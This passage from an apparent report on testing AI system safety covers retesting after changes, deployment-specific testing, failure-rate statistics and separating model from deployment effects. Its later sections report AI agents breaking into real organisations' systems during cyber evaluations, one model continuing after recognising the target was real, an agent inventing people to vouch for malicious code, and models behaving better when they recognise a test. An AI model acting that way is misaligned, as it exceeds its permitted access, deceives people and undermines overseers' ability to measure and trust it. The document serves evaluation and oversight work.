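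The distinction also matters when people interpret accidents. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, disclosed that an autonomous agent had broken into part of its infrastructure. OpenAI linked the intrusion to its internal cyber evaluations, which it had run with reduced safeguards. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that the disclosures don't show that ordinary access to hosted models caused the intrusion. But the evaluation was also a system in use, with consequences for another company, and a test without safeguards was the relevant test for that system.

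Safeguards also hindered Hugging Face's response to the attack. When the company asked commercial models to help analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the attacker, the models refused because the material contained real attack commands. The company finished the analysis with an open model on its own machines. Because the safeguards caused the refusals, a test with safeguards off would not have revealed this problem.

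### When a change requires retesting

A builder can't rerun every test after every small edit, so a reasonable rule is to stop relying on an old score when anything changes the model's weights, the text or tools it receives, or what happens to its output. The builder can use the score again if the old and new systems, compared on the same items, differ by less than a margin fixed beforehand. Gringras's margin of two points is a sensible default for an average score, though a hospital may want a smaller one for dangerous advice.

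The comparison has to allow for individual marks that change for no important reason. In Kaya's study, marks changed on 3.0% to 10.1% of prompts even for 8-bit copies, whose rates of harmful output didn't shift detectably. In *The Instability of Safety* (2025), 6.7% to 12.0% of prompts got highly inconsistent responses when researchers varied only the random seed and the temperature, a setting for how random the output is. A few changed marks are therefore not evidence of harm, so the comparison should look at whether the changes mostly go in one direction.

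Suppose the hospital's builder compresses the model and reruns the 1,000 items. If 32 passes become failures and 28 failures become passes, the score falls by 0.4 points. The 90% interval for the change, which is the usual choice for showing equivalence, runs from −1.7 to +0.9. That is entirely within two points, so the builder can keep the old score. If 45 passes become failures and 15 failures become passes, the score falls by 3 points and the interval runs from −4.3 to −1.7. The builder then has to treat the compressed model as a different system.

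With too few items, the interval will be too wide to support either conclusion. If 10% of marks change, the builder needs at least 680 items to show equivalence within two points, and more if changes in one direction outnumber those in the other. Finding no difference on only 100 items is therefore not enough to show equivalence.

The average score can stay steady even when the system starts failing on dangerous requests, so the builder should also mark the most serious test items in advance, rerun any that newly fail, and hold back the change if they keep failing. The builder should run the same comparison on harmless requests to check whether the system now wrongly refuses more of them.

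Some changes need more than a comparison on the old items:

| Change | What to test |
|---|---|
| System prompt, settings, filter, compression, host or announced model update | The same harmful and harmless items, before and after |
| Fine-tuning | The same, plus new items that are not in the training data |
| Scaffold | The same, plus a check of what each call receives and a reading of some raw answers |
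| New tool or permission | New items that try to misuse it, because the old ones never gave the model the chance |
| No announced change | A short version of the test, repeated on a schedule |

The scheduled test is the only protection against silent updates. It can be small, since its purpose is to show when the builder should run the full comparison. The builder has to save the old system's answers in advance for that comparison, because a host may withdraw the old version at any time.

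## Checking a score as a measure of safety in one deployment

Even if the hospital's chatbot has passed every test of the complete system, the hospital doesn't know how often it will harm patients, because that also depends on what patients ask, which answers staff check and how much damage a wrong answer does. A chatbot that is fine for questions about visiting hours might be dangerous for questions about insulin.

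Several bodies in Singapore have worked on testing individual deployments. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) describes a project that matched 17 organisations using generative AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. One lesson was that tolerance for error depends on the use, and is lower in a clinic than in customer service. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, drew on the project for a set of voluntary guidelines, and Singapore's AI Safety Institute (AISI) published an adapted version of the guidelines in July 2026.

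The deployer names the harm and who would suffer it, collects realistic requests, and sends them by the route users take. The test includes any human review the real product has. The deployer sets a limit before seeing the results, and later compares them with what happens in use.

### The harm and who suffers it

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026) recommends listing the ways people will commonly use an application, then checking each for five risks: inaccuracy, biased decisions, undesirable content, leaked data and adversarial prompts. Its example is a chatbot that hospital staff use to summarise medical histories and to suggest how urgently a patient needs care. A summary might omit a condition or invent one. The advice on urgency might be wrong, or might systematically recommend less care for some groups of patients. Leaked data is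 a smaller concern because only staff use the chatbot, but it would matter more if patients used it.

The people at risk are not always the users. IMDA gives the example of a diagnosis tool that doctors use, where a mistake harms the patient. Doctors could be pleased with such a tool even if it makes errors they haven't noticed.

### Realistic requests, sent by the users' route

Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) advises evaluators to base test requests on the system's actual use. For example, they should ask a system that writes medical notes to summarise consultations rather than answer multiple-choice questions. The requests should cover every relevant topic and include both vague and clear questions, from both harmless and malicious users. A deployer without enough real examples can generate artificial ones from a small set of good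 examples, but should have experts check the artificial ones and compare them with real user logs.

The tester should also access the system as a user would, with the same tools, filters and memory. If the hospital's chatbot remembers last week's conversation, a test that starts every conversation afresh will miss errors that the memory causes. The tester has to isolate the test environment from live systems, so that a test booking doesn't take a real patient's appointment. For agents, Singapore AISI recommends checking whether the agent did what it claims to have done, since an agent may report a refund that it never issued.

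The legal-research tools whose vendors promised no hallucinations show why the finished product needs testing. *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 study by Magesh and colleagues as evidence that generative AI systems have produced incorrect legal references. A test of the model or the database alone could have missed such errors.

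### Three kinds of testing in NIST's pilot

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tried combining three kinds of test in its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. NIST's *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) describes model testing, which confirms that an application can do what its makers claim; red teaming, which puts it under stress; and field testing, which examines how people use it in ordinary tasks. According to NIST, field testing can reveal how often an application helps or harms people, and which people. But volunteers do the tasks in what NIST calls "pseudo-real world conditions", so field testing still only simulates a deployment.

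*Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, reports that five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot. Each application did one or more of three tasks: discussing a TV series without spoilers, planning meals around a person's diet, and giving travel information. The tasks stood in for more serious risks. A spoiler, for example, represented private or dangerous information that the application should withhold.

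NIST (2025) published example scores for three combinations of an application and a task. The scores run from 0 to 10, and higher scores mean more risk.

| Kind of testing | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model testing (fixed prompts) | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field testing | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |

NIST warns against comparing the columns because each covers a different application and task. Within each column, the scores vary by test method. Fixed prompts gave the lowest risk score for the travel planner and the TV guide, but by far the highest for the meal planner. Anyone relying on fixed prompts alone would have underestimated the risk for the first two applications and perhaps overestimated it for the third.

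The choice of prompts may explain much of this. The travel planner had only five prompts, the TV guide three and the meal planner eight, and the meal prompts were demanding. One asked for hamburgers for a person with coeliac disease, and another asked for food "the more raw, the better". The published scores also have no margins of error, which NIST is still working on. The scores are better evidence that the testing method matters than of how safe any of the applications is.

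Field testers and trained annotators also judged the same applications differently. The field testers' answers gave risk scores of 1.67 for the travel planner and 2.03 for the meal planner, while annotators who read the conversations gave 3.06 and 3.56. For the TV guide, the field testers saw more risk than the annotators did. A person planning a trip often can't tell that a bus route is invented until they try to catch the bus, so user satisfaction is weak evidence of accuracy.

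GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA is not a certification programme and that later versions are meant to let agencies adjust the scores to their own tolerance for risk.

### Reweighting a score to a deployment's requests

A deployer can make a rough estimate before running any tests of its own, provided the benchmark's results are available by category. Suppose a model fails on 0.1% of ordinary requests, 2% of medical requests and 10% of adversarial requests, which people write to provoke a failure. If a share $w_k$ of a deployment's requests belong to category $k$, and the model fails on a share $r_k$ of that category, the expected failure rate is:

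$$R = \sum_{k} w_k\, r_k$$

| | Ordinary | Medical | Adversarial | Expected failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark with equal weights | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 4.0% |
| Office tool | 98% | 1.5% | 0.5% | 0.18% |
| Health chatbot | 58% | 40% | 2% | 1.06% |

Neither product's failure rate matches the benchmark's 4.0%. The health chatbot fails about six times as often as the office tool, although both run the same model. The calculation also shows which fixes would help the health chatbot most. Medical requests cause about three-quarters of its failures, so halving the failure rate on them would lower its overall failure rate to 0.66%. Eliminating every adversarial failure would lower it only to 0.86%.

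The estimate mainly assumes that requests within each category are as hard in the deployment as in the benchmark. If real patients describe their symptoms vaguely and the model fails on 3% of their medical questions instead of 2%, the total failure rate rises to 1.46%. The hospital also has to know its mix of requests. If 4% are adversarial and 56% are ordinary, the total is 1.26%. The estimate also assumes that the categories cover everything people ask, and that the benchmark tested the deployed system and defined failure the same way.

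The formula also counts all failures equally, whether the chatbot is rude or recommends a fatal dose. A hospital could weight each category by severity, but it would probably learn more by calculating a separate rate for errors that could injure someone.

In its own test, the hospital should use most of its test requests on the category that contributes most to the uncertainty. If it splits 3,000 test requests equally among the three categories, the 95% margin of error on the 1.06% is about 0.37 percentage points either way. If it instead makes about 70% of the test requests medical, 23% ordinary and 7% adversarial, the margin shrinks to about 0.29 points.

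### What a test with no failures can rule out

Serious failures may be so rare that a test finds none. That doesn't show that the rate is zero. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent trials is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

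After 3,000 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could still be about 0.1%, or 1,000 failures per million uses. To support its claim of fewer than one injurious error in 1,000 answers about medicines, the hospital therefore needs about 3,000 such answers with no injurious error. If reviewers find one, it needs about 4,700 answers in total. Showing a rate below one in a million, as some safety engineers aim to, would take about three million trials without a failure. For a rate that low, a deployer needs another kind of protection, such as preventing the chatbot from stating doses.

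Even the 0.1% limit depends on conditions that a small test may not meet. The trials have to be a random sample of the requests the chatbot will get. If reviewers notice only half the errors, the limit doubles to 0.2%. If the 3,000 answers come from 300 conversations that each tend to go well or badly as a whole, the test is closer to one with 300 independent trials, and the limit rises to about 1%.

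### Setting the threshold

IMDA advises organisations to set a threshold before testing, so that they don't adjust it to suit the results. They can still revise it afterwards for a good reason, such as having added a downstream safeguard. For outputs that could cause severe or irreversible harm, IMDA recommends a "hard gate", meaning that the system must not fail on any relevant test prompt. Where no absolute limit is obvious, the organisation can compare the system with human performance, similar products, the underlying model or the previous version.

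Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, combines the two approaches. It sends an application up to 1,600 prompts designed to provoke unsafe or embarrassing answers, and its default pass mark is 95% safe responses. An application could give 80 unsafe responses to the full set and still pass. IMDA explains that most users are harmless and that no application can resist every creative attack. But a single failure of the most serious kind, such as harmful specialist advice, requires investigation whatever the overall score.

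A chatbot that clears a hard gate by passing all 50 of a test's prompts about self-harm could still fail on nearly 6% of similar requests. IMDA recommends fixing and retesting a system until it passes, but acknowledges that the system may still fail in unusual cases. The retest should include new prompts, because the builder may have fixed only the responses to the prompts that failed.

### Staff review

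If staff check answers before patients see them, the test should include those staff. When they catch a share $c_k$ of the errors in category $k$, the rate that reaches patients is:

$$R = \sum_{k} w_k\, r_k\, (1 - c_k)$$

If pharmacists check all of the health chatbot's medical answers and catch 80% of the errors, while nobody checks its other answers, the failure rate falls from 1.06% to 0.42%. Nearly half of the remaining failures then come from adversarial requests.

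The hospital has to measure the 80% catch rate under normal working conditions. A pharmacist who knows that a study is under way and has 50 answers to read will probably catch a larger share of the errors than a pharmacist who has to clear 400 before lunch. IMDA warns that when a system produces a lot of output, reviewers may tire or start to trust it too much. The hospital could measure the catch rate by adding known errors to the ordinary queue, with a second check that stops them before they reach a patient.

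### When experts disagree about what is safe

Someone also has to decide which answers count as failures. A pharmacist can check an answer about a dose by looking up the right figure. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* that answers about mental health are much harder to judge. They asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 responses from four language models on eight factors, including the severity of potential harm and the response's empathy. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the five-point scales together and practising on examples.

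They still agreed poorly, with an overall intraclass correlation of 0.269. In this case, the intraclass correlation is the share of variance in ratings that reflects real differences between responses, and researchers usually consider anything under 0.40 poor. It was 0.186 for the severity of harm and 0.161 for the likelihood of harm. They disagreed more about responses on suicide and self-harm than about those on ADHD.

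A correlation can be low partly because the responses were too similar to tell apart. On average, ratings differed from a response's mean rating by only about half a point. But some of the disagreement was plainly about standards. On the factor for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 because they didn't explicitly remind the user that they were from an AI and not a professional. Another psychiatrist, who was satisfied if a response suggested professional help and did not claim to be therapy, gave only ratings of 3, 4 and 5. With a pass mark of 3, at most 8% of the responses would have passed with the first psychiatrist, and all of them with the second.

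More raters would make the average more stable. Averaging three psychiatrists' ratings raised reliability to 0.525, and the standard formula implies that about 11 psychiatrists would be needed to reach 0.8. However, Jafari and colleagues argue that such an average may not match any psychiatrist's clinical judgement. They base this on interviews in which one psychiatrist prioritised avoiding harm, another prioritised keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context. The study included only three psychiatrists and used prompts written by the researchers, so it can't show how common these positions are or how much experts would disagree about real patients' messages.

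A hospital has to choose a standard for judging responses before it starts marking them. It could turn contested ideas into questions with clearer answers, such as whether the response gave a crisis number. Where its clinicians still disagree, it should report the failure rate from each clinician's marks as well as the average, and discuss any response that one of them considers dangerous.

### Comparing models when no labelled benchmark exists

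Many deployers can't find a benchmark with expert labels for their language and field. Gautam, Schwall and colleagues (2026), in *When No Benchmark Exists*, developed a way to compare candidate models in this situation and tried it on Norwegian public services. Their tool, SimpleAudit, starts from a set of written scenarios. For each one, a language model acting as the auditor plays the user and questions the candidate over several turns, and another acting as the judge rates the conversation from 0 (most severe failure) to 4. With $N$ scenarios and ratings $s_i$:

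$$\text{Score} = \frac{100}{4N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

The tool separately reports the critical rate, the share of scenarios rated 0, because a good average can hide severe failures.

Without labels, nobody can check whether the ratings are right. Gautam and colleagues check instead whether the tool behaves like a working instrument:

- **Does it detect a known difference?** They compared normal models with copies whose refusal behaviour had been removed. If one run of each is picked at random, the normal model should have the higher score. With reliable auditors and judges, this happened at least 89% of the time for models of every size tested.
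- **Do the scores depend mainly on the candidate?** The candidate had the largest effect on scores, with a partial $\eta^2$ of 0.52, compared with 0.28 for the auditor and 0.25 for the judge. Partial $\eta^2$ measures each factor's effect with the others set aside, so the three figures can add up to more than 1.
- **Do repeated runs agree?** For normal models, a single run was typically 8.3 points away from the ten-run average, and an average of nine runs was 0.9 points away.

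The choice of auditor and judge still matters a lot. The smallest judge gave a mild rating or a pass to 44% of the conversations that a much stronger judge considered severe failures, while the two largest local judges did so for about 10%. A judge that is equally strict with every candidate distorts a comparison little, but an auditor can change its result. A weak auditor doesn't test the candidates hard enough, and a very strong one makes even the safer candidates fail, so the differences between them disappear.

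The researchers then compared Borealis and Gemma 3, two model families that an agency could run on its own machines, on 36 Norwegian scenarios with ten runs each.

| Model size (parameters) | Borealis score | Lead over Gemma (points) | Difference in critical rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 4.6 | +0.8 | −2.5 |
| 4 billion | 27.9 | +14.2 | −23.9 |
| 12 billion | 42.3 | +7.0 | −4.7 |
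| 27 billion | 43.7 | +6.0 | −7.5 |

Borealis did better than Gemma overall at every size, though its lead at the smallest size was within the variation between runs. In the language category, the two families scored about the same, but Borealis had more critical failures at three of the four sizes. An agency that cared most about language scenarios might reasonably choose Gemma.

The comparison also can't show that either model is good enough. The largest Borealis model was the best candidate, but it passed only 21.7% of scenarios and failed critically on 15.3%. Repeating the runs doesn't show whether a model is good enough, or whether another 36 scenarios would produce a different ranking. Gautam and colleagues say their results don't certify safety and present them as evidence for experts to review.

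The first check shows only that the tool can detect a model that complies with harmful requests, because that is what removing refusals creates. A hospital worried about wrong doses would need a different comparison, such as one between a chatbot with correct dosing tables and a copy with errors planted in them.

### Models that recognise tests

A test can also mislead because the model recognises it as a test and behaves better than it would with real users. Suppose the model recognises a share $a$ of the test requests and fails on a share $f_1$ of those, but fails on a share $f_0$ of requests that it takes to be real. The measured failure rate is:

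$$F = a f_1 + (1 - a) f_0$$

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test items as tests ($a$), and fails on 1% of those ($f_1$) and 5% of the rest ($f_0$). Its measured failure rate is 1.8%, but if it treats every request in deployment as real, its failure rate there is 5%. A larger test would only measure the 1.8% more precisely. The tester can't work out the 5% from the measured rate alone, because many combinations of $a$, $f_1$ and $f_0$ give the same rate.

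The reweighting formula and the bound for tests with no failures both assume that the model treats test requests like real ones, which may not hold if the model recognizes that it is being tested. Gautam and colleagues cite *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham et al., 2025), among other work, on this problem. Version 2.0 of the auditing tool Petri, which Anthropic released in January 2026, includes measures against recognition. SimpleAudit has none, and Gautam and colleagues switched off Petri's when they compared the two tools. They regard recognition as a concern mainly for frontier models and leave open whether it matters for the smaller models in their study.

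A deployer can check whether a model behaves differently when it recognises a test by writing each request in two versions, one that looks like a test and one that looks like an ordinary message. If the model fails more often on the ordinary-looking version, it may be recognising tests, though the ordinary version could also be harder. Finding no difference doesn't prove that the model behaves the same in use, because it might recognise both versions as tests.

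### Tests built from real traffic

Requests taken from actual use avoid several of these problems because they come in the proportions that the reweighting formula needs, are in patients' own words, and probably look less like a test. Weidinger and colleagues consider Anthropic's Clio and the Allen Institute for AI's WildBench promising steps towards tests based on natural conversations. To estimate how often failures occur, a deployer needs a random sample of these requests, not cases chosen for past misbehaviour, such as the environments that OpenAI replayed.

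Replaying recorded conversations is most reliable for a single next answer, because once a new model answers differently from the old one, the patient's recorded reply may no longer make sense. The record also leaves out people who gave up on the old system, and a new product has no record. The messages are private, and Singapore AISI advises evaluators to collect as little data as they can and to anonymise it early.

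For *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who had developed AI safety benchmarks. Those in industry said they evaluated deployed systems with red teaming, user logs and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One interviewee thought that companies often publicise safety benchmarks as part of a PR campaign, and another worried that the benchmarks give developers a false sense of safety.

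The interviews also suggest why the gap persists. Some of the developers didn't know whether anyone was using their benchmark, so they had little reason to maintain it, and only one of the five updated theirs regularly. Companies rarely share their internal tests, so outsiders can't judge whether those are any better. Five people recruited partly through the researchers' own contacts can't represent the whole field, but even these benchmark developers turn to other evidence when they have to judge a working product.

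### Comparing the test with outcomes in use

Once the chatbot is live, the hospital can check how well its test predicted failures by marking a random sample of conversations to the same standard as the test. If the test predicted a failure rate of 1.06%, reviewers who mark 2,000 answers from the first month should find about 21 failures. If they find 40, or 2%, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

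The hospital can then check whether patients are asking different things. If medical questions make up 60% of requests instead of 40%, with ordinary requests down to 38%, the predicted rate is 1.44%. That accounts for less than half of the gap, so the chatbot must also be failing more often within some categories than it did in the test. The hospital can next read the failed answers to see what the test requests lacked. Weidinger and colleagues describe AI-written code that passes its tests but that users often misunderstand and misapply. The remedy in that case is to also test whether people can understand the code.

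Reports from patients and staff can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for. Weidinger and colleagues describe how a US database of vaccine side effects helped doctors discover heart inflammation in some recipients of the COVID-19 vaccine, which led to a warning and different dosage advice for males aged 12 to 17. But reports can't replace the random sample, because people report only the errors they notice. A patient who takes a slightly wrong dose and feels unwell may never connect the symptoms with the chatbot.

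## Telling the model's share from the deployment's when one model runs in many places

Suppose the hospital's chatbot fails twice as often in use as its test predicted. The hospital may blame the model, and the developer may blame the hospital's prompt or its patients' unusual questions. The hospital can't settle this from its own records, because they cover only one model in one place.

### One table for models and deployments

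One model may run in thousands of deployments, and one deployment may use several models, for example when a chatbot passes easy questions to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. Statisticians call data with this structure crossed, unlike school data, which are nested because each pupil belongs to one class and each class to one school. The crossed data fit in a table with a row for each model and a column for each deployment, though most cells are empty because few deployers try more than one or two models.

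The usual statistical model for such a table is:

$$Y_{mdi} = \mu + \alpha_m + \beta_d + \gamma_{md} + \varepsilon_{mdi}$$

Here $Y_{mdi}$ is the outcome of use $i$ of model $m$ in deployment $d$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The model effect $\alpha_m$ is how far the model departs from that average across all deployments. The deployment effect $\beta_d$ is how far the deployment, including its prompt, tools, users and oversight, departs from that average across all models. The interaction $\gamma_{md}$ is any further departure specific to this model in this deployment, and $\varepsilon_{mdi}$ is chance variation.

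If each deployment uses only one model, only the sum $\mu + \alpha_m + \beta_d + \gamma_{md}$ can be estimated from its records. More records reduce the effect of chance, but there are still infinitely many ways to divide the sum among its terms. Averaging over many deployments of each model helps a little. If deployers chose models at random, the deployment effects and interactions would tend to cancel in each model's average. But a hospital probably looks for a cautious model and a hobbyist for a cheap one, so a model's average also reflects who chose it. Even with random choices, nobody could separate a deployment's effect from its interaction with the only model it uses.

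An invented example shows how misleading a half-empty table can be. The figures are failures per 1,000 uses:

| | Deployment 1 | Deployment 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 10 | 6 |
| Model B | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | 3 | 7 | 5 |

Someone who sees only A in deployment 2 and B in deployment 1 would conclude that A is worse by 6. The full table shows that A is worse by only 2 on average, and better by 2 in deployment 1. The other 4 points come from deployment 2 having more failures on average. A is worse by 6 within deployment 2, but the two-cell comparison matches that gap only because B does equally well in both deployments, which nobody could know from those two cells.

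A third cell may not help. Suppose the analyst also learns that A has 2 failures in deployment 1. A's rate is 8 higher in deployment 2. Without an interaction, B's rate would also be 8 higher there, at 12, but it is actually 4.

When the model and deployment interact, the model's share of a difference also depends on which one is changed first in the calculation. B has 4 failures in deployment 1, and A has 10 in deployment 2. If the deployment changes first, B stays at 4 and the change of model adds all 6. If the model changes first, failures fall to 2 and the change of deployment then adds 8. The model's share is therefore either +6 or −2. Averaging the two orders gives 2 for the model and 4 for the deployment, which matches the differences between the averages in the table. That is a reasonable convention, but a hospital choosing a model needs the figures in the column for its own deployment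 instead.

The ranking can also change with how a model's use is split between deployments. If 90% of A's use is in deployment 1, its pooled rate is 2.8 and it looks safer than B, which has a rate of 4 everywhere. If only 10% is in deployment 1, A's pooled rate is 9.2 and it looks less safe than B. The two models tie when 75% of A's use is in deployment 1. A ranking of models by their failure rates across all customers would therefore partly reflect differences between the customers.

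### Four ways to separate them

| Design | What it estimates | What has to hold | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap models within one deployment | The difference between the models in that deployment | The prompt, tools and mix of requests are the same and suit both models | Thousands of marked uses |
| Move one configuration to another deployment | How the new setting affects that model | The configuration really is unchanged, and both sites mark failures alike | Cooperation between organisations |
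| Switch off one component at a time | What each component adds while the others are on | No other component covers for the missing one | A safe copy of the system |
| Match field records | The difference between models after adjusting for known factors | No unrecorded factor affects both the choice of model and the failures | Little money, but the evidence is weak |

The most direct design is a swap, in which the hospital sends each incoming question to A or B at random and keeps everything else the same. In deployment 1, this would show that A has 2 fewer failures per 1,000 uses than B, but that result would be wrong for deployment 2. Because failures are rare, the hospital would need about 12,000 marked uses of each model to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 2 and 4 failures per 1,000.

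Swapping models can be unfair to the new one, because the builder has usually spent months adjusting the prompt to the old one. The hospital can first run the comparison with the existing prompt, which shows what would happen if it switched tomorrow. It can then adjust the prompt to each model and run the comparison again to see which product could become better. It can avoid risk to patients by giving the second model copies of the questions and withholding its answers.

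Moving one configuration to a second hospital shows how much the deployment affects the result. Reynolds argues that the repeated unit in a study has to match the claim. For example, to claim that a tool will work in another office, an evaluator has to run the complete task there, including the review. A thousand more answers from the first hospital would only make the estimate for that hospital more precise. The result applies only to the model that moved. In the invented table, moving model A from deployment 1 to deployment 2 adds 8 failures, while moving model B adds none.

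Removing components one at a time can badly underestimate how much each one contributes. Suppose a hospital chatbot without safeguards would give 20 dangerous answers per 1,000, and a filter and a pharmacist would each catch the same 18. With both in place, 2 get through, and 2 still get through if the hospital removes either one. Each looks useless, but removing both would let all 20 through. Testing every combination would reveal this, but a system with five removable components has 32 combinations, compared with six configurations when the tester removes one at a time.

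Field records are the cheapest source, and the most useful ones come from deployers that change models. Suppose a hospital's failure rate falls from 8 per 1,000 to 5 after it switches models, while a similar hospital that keeps its old model falls from 8 to 6 over the same months. The switch then seems to have prevented 1 failure per 1,000, not 3. This assumes that the two rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, which is doubtful if the first hospital switched because of a scandal and also retrained its staff.

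### Failures that deployments share

Suppose 50 hospitals use the same model, and each has a 2% chance of a serious failure in any month. On average, one hospital a month has a failure. If the failures are independent, the chance that ten or more hospitals fail in the same month is about one in 20 million. But if every failure comes from a faulty update to the model, no hospital fails in 98% of months and all 50 fail together in the other 2%. The two cases present very different risks to a health ministry, even though the risk to each hospital is the same.

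For the same reason, good results from 50 hospitals are weaker evidence than they seem. They say a lot about how this model does in hospitals, but very little about health chatbots in general. In Reynolds's words, "Twenty outputs from one build aren't twenty systems". Let $V_m$ be the variance between models and $V_d$ the variance between deployments of one model. If an evaluator studies $n_m$ models in $n_d$ separate deployments each, the variance of the overall average is:

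$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar{Y}) = \frac{V_m}{n_m} + \frac{V_d}{n_m n_d}$$

With $V_m = 4$ and $V_d = 16$, one model in 50 hospitals gives a variance of 4.32, while ten models in five hospitals each give 0.72. Both designs use 50 hospitals, but adding hospitals to the first never reduces the uncertainty from having only one model.

Deployments can share a failure even when their models differ. If several developers hire the same firm to build their test environments, one mistake by that firm can affect all of them.

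### Grok's instructions

In July 2025 Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to code upstream of the bot. The update was live for about 16 hours and had restored old instructions, including one not to fear offending people who are politically correct. xAI removed the code and said the fault was independent of the underlying language model.

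This resembles a removal test on one component. The timing is good evidence that the instructions were a cause, and a firm using the same model through the API would not have received them. The timing is weaker evidence that the model played no part. Another model given the same instructions might have been rude without praising Hitler, which would mean that the model and the instructions caused the praise together. Researchers could test this by giving the old instructions to several models and comparing their replies to the same posts.

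The operator's share of responsibility is clearer than in most cases because xAI trained the model, wrote the instructions and ran the bot, so it was responsible for both the model and the prompt, however much each contributed.

### One contractor and several developers

In July 2026 Anthropic searched 141,006 of its cybersecurity evaluation runs for signs that a model had reached the internet. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that in six runs, which made up three incidents, Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations. All three incidents involved environments run by Irregular, a security firm that tests models for AI companies. The prompts described the environment as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

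Other companies soon reported similar events. Meta confirmed that one of its models had exploited a vulnerability after Irregular inadvertently gave it internet access (Fortune, 2026). In a post on third-party cyber evaluations, OpenAI (2026) described an incident at Irregular separate from the Hugging Face intrusion. In September Google confirmed that Gemini had entered the systems of three companies during an Irregular test in May. Irregular said the same problem had affected the other companies, according to ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026).

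Models from four developers therefore attacked real targets through one contractor's environments. This is strong evidence about the set-up, because the models had different training but all had an open connection that should have been closed. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) points out that the Hugging Face case was different, because OpenAI's agent escaped by exploiting an unknown vulnerability. ComplexDiscovery likewise warns against reading the incidents as one escape repeated four times. Counting them together would combine a failure to contain a model with a failure to close a network connection.

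The models may still have differed in what they did after getting through. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.7, the oldest of its three models, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, but that did not make it stop. Mythos 5 suspected that it was on the real internet, but then reasoned that it was in a simulation after all. An unreleased research model concluded that its target was real and stopped.

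Each model faced a different scenario, so any difference in behavior could come from the model or the scenario, as in the half-empty table. The incidents therefore don't establish that newer models behave better. The clues also differed. The research model identified the system it had entered as belonging to a cloud account unconnected with the exercise, while Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5 may never have had such a clear sign. Anthropic says that the incidents were not a controlled comparison and that it would need more testing to be confident.

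ETV Bharat draws a similar contrast between companies, writing that Gemini stopped itself and Claude did not, but one of the three Claude models did stop itself. The claim that Gemini stopped before doing further damage comes from Google, and Gemini had already entered the systems by then.

Rates would be more informative than anecdotes, but the ones needed to compare companies are missing. Anthropic's six runs are about 4 in every 100,000 it reviewed. To compare this with Meta or Google, an analyst would need to know how many runs those companies' models had, how many of those runs had an open connection, and how many made the intended target impossible to reach.

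Irregular may have the data for a better comparison. Anthropic and OpenAI each describe a challenge whose fictional target shared its name with a real website, and Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm, Google confirms* describes a very similar one for Gemini. If all three developers' models got the same challenge, Irregular's logs contain something close to a model swap, provided they also include the runs in which nothing went wrong.

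Anthropic considers its incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. This is persuasive as an account of how the models first reached real systems, since they had been told they could not reach any. It is less persuasive for Opus 4.7, which continued after recognising that the target was real. Anthropic also states that the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour. This claim is about a component, and it can be tested by replaying the six runs with the safeguards on.

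Choosing a different model would not have fixed the operators' failure to notice the open connection. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular noticed it for months, although the earliest incident dates from April. Anthropic acknowledges that live monitoring or checking the connections beforehand could have revealed it.

### 122 runs at the UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) also had an incident that month. It was comparing two simulated networks by having seven models attack them in a total of 122 runs. Its *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the real internet, spread over 10 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it, but a human maintainer refused the code.

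Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, both in one run. That leaves nine affected runs for Mythos 5:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models together | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The share of runs affected is a better measure than the number of actions, because several actions in one run are usually parts of the same plan. Mythos 5 looks more than eight times as bad as GPT-5.6 Sol by number of actions, and seven times as bad by share of runs. If the runs were independent, a difference this large between the two models would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. The five other models had fewer than nine runs each on average. A model with nine clean runs could still have a true rate of up to 28%, so these runs aren't enough to establish that any one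 of the five is safer than Mythos 5.

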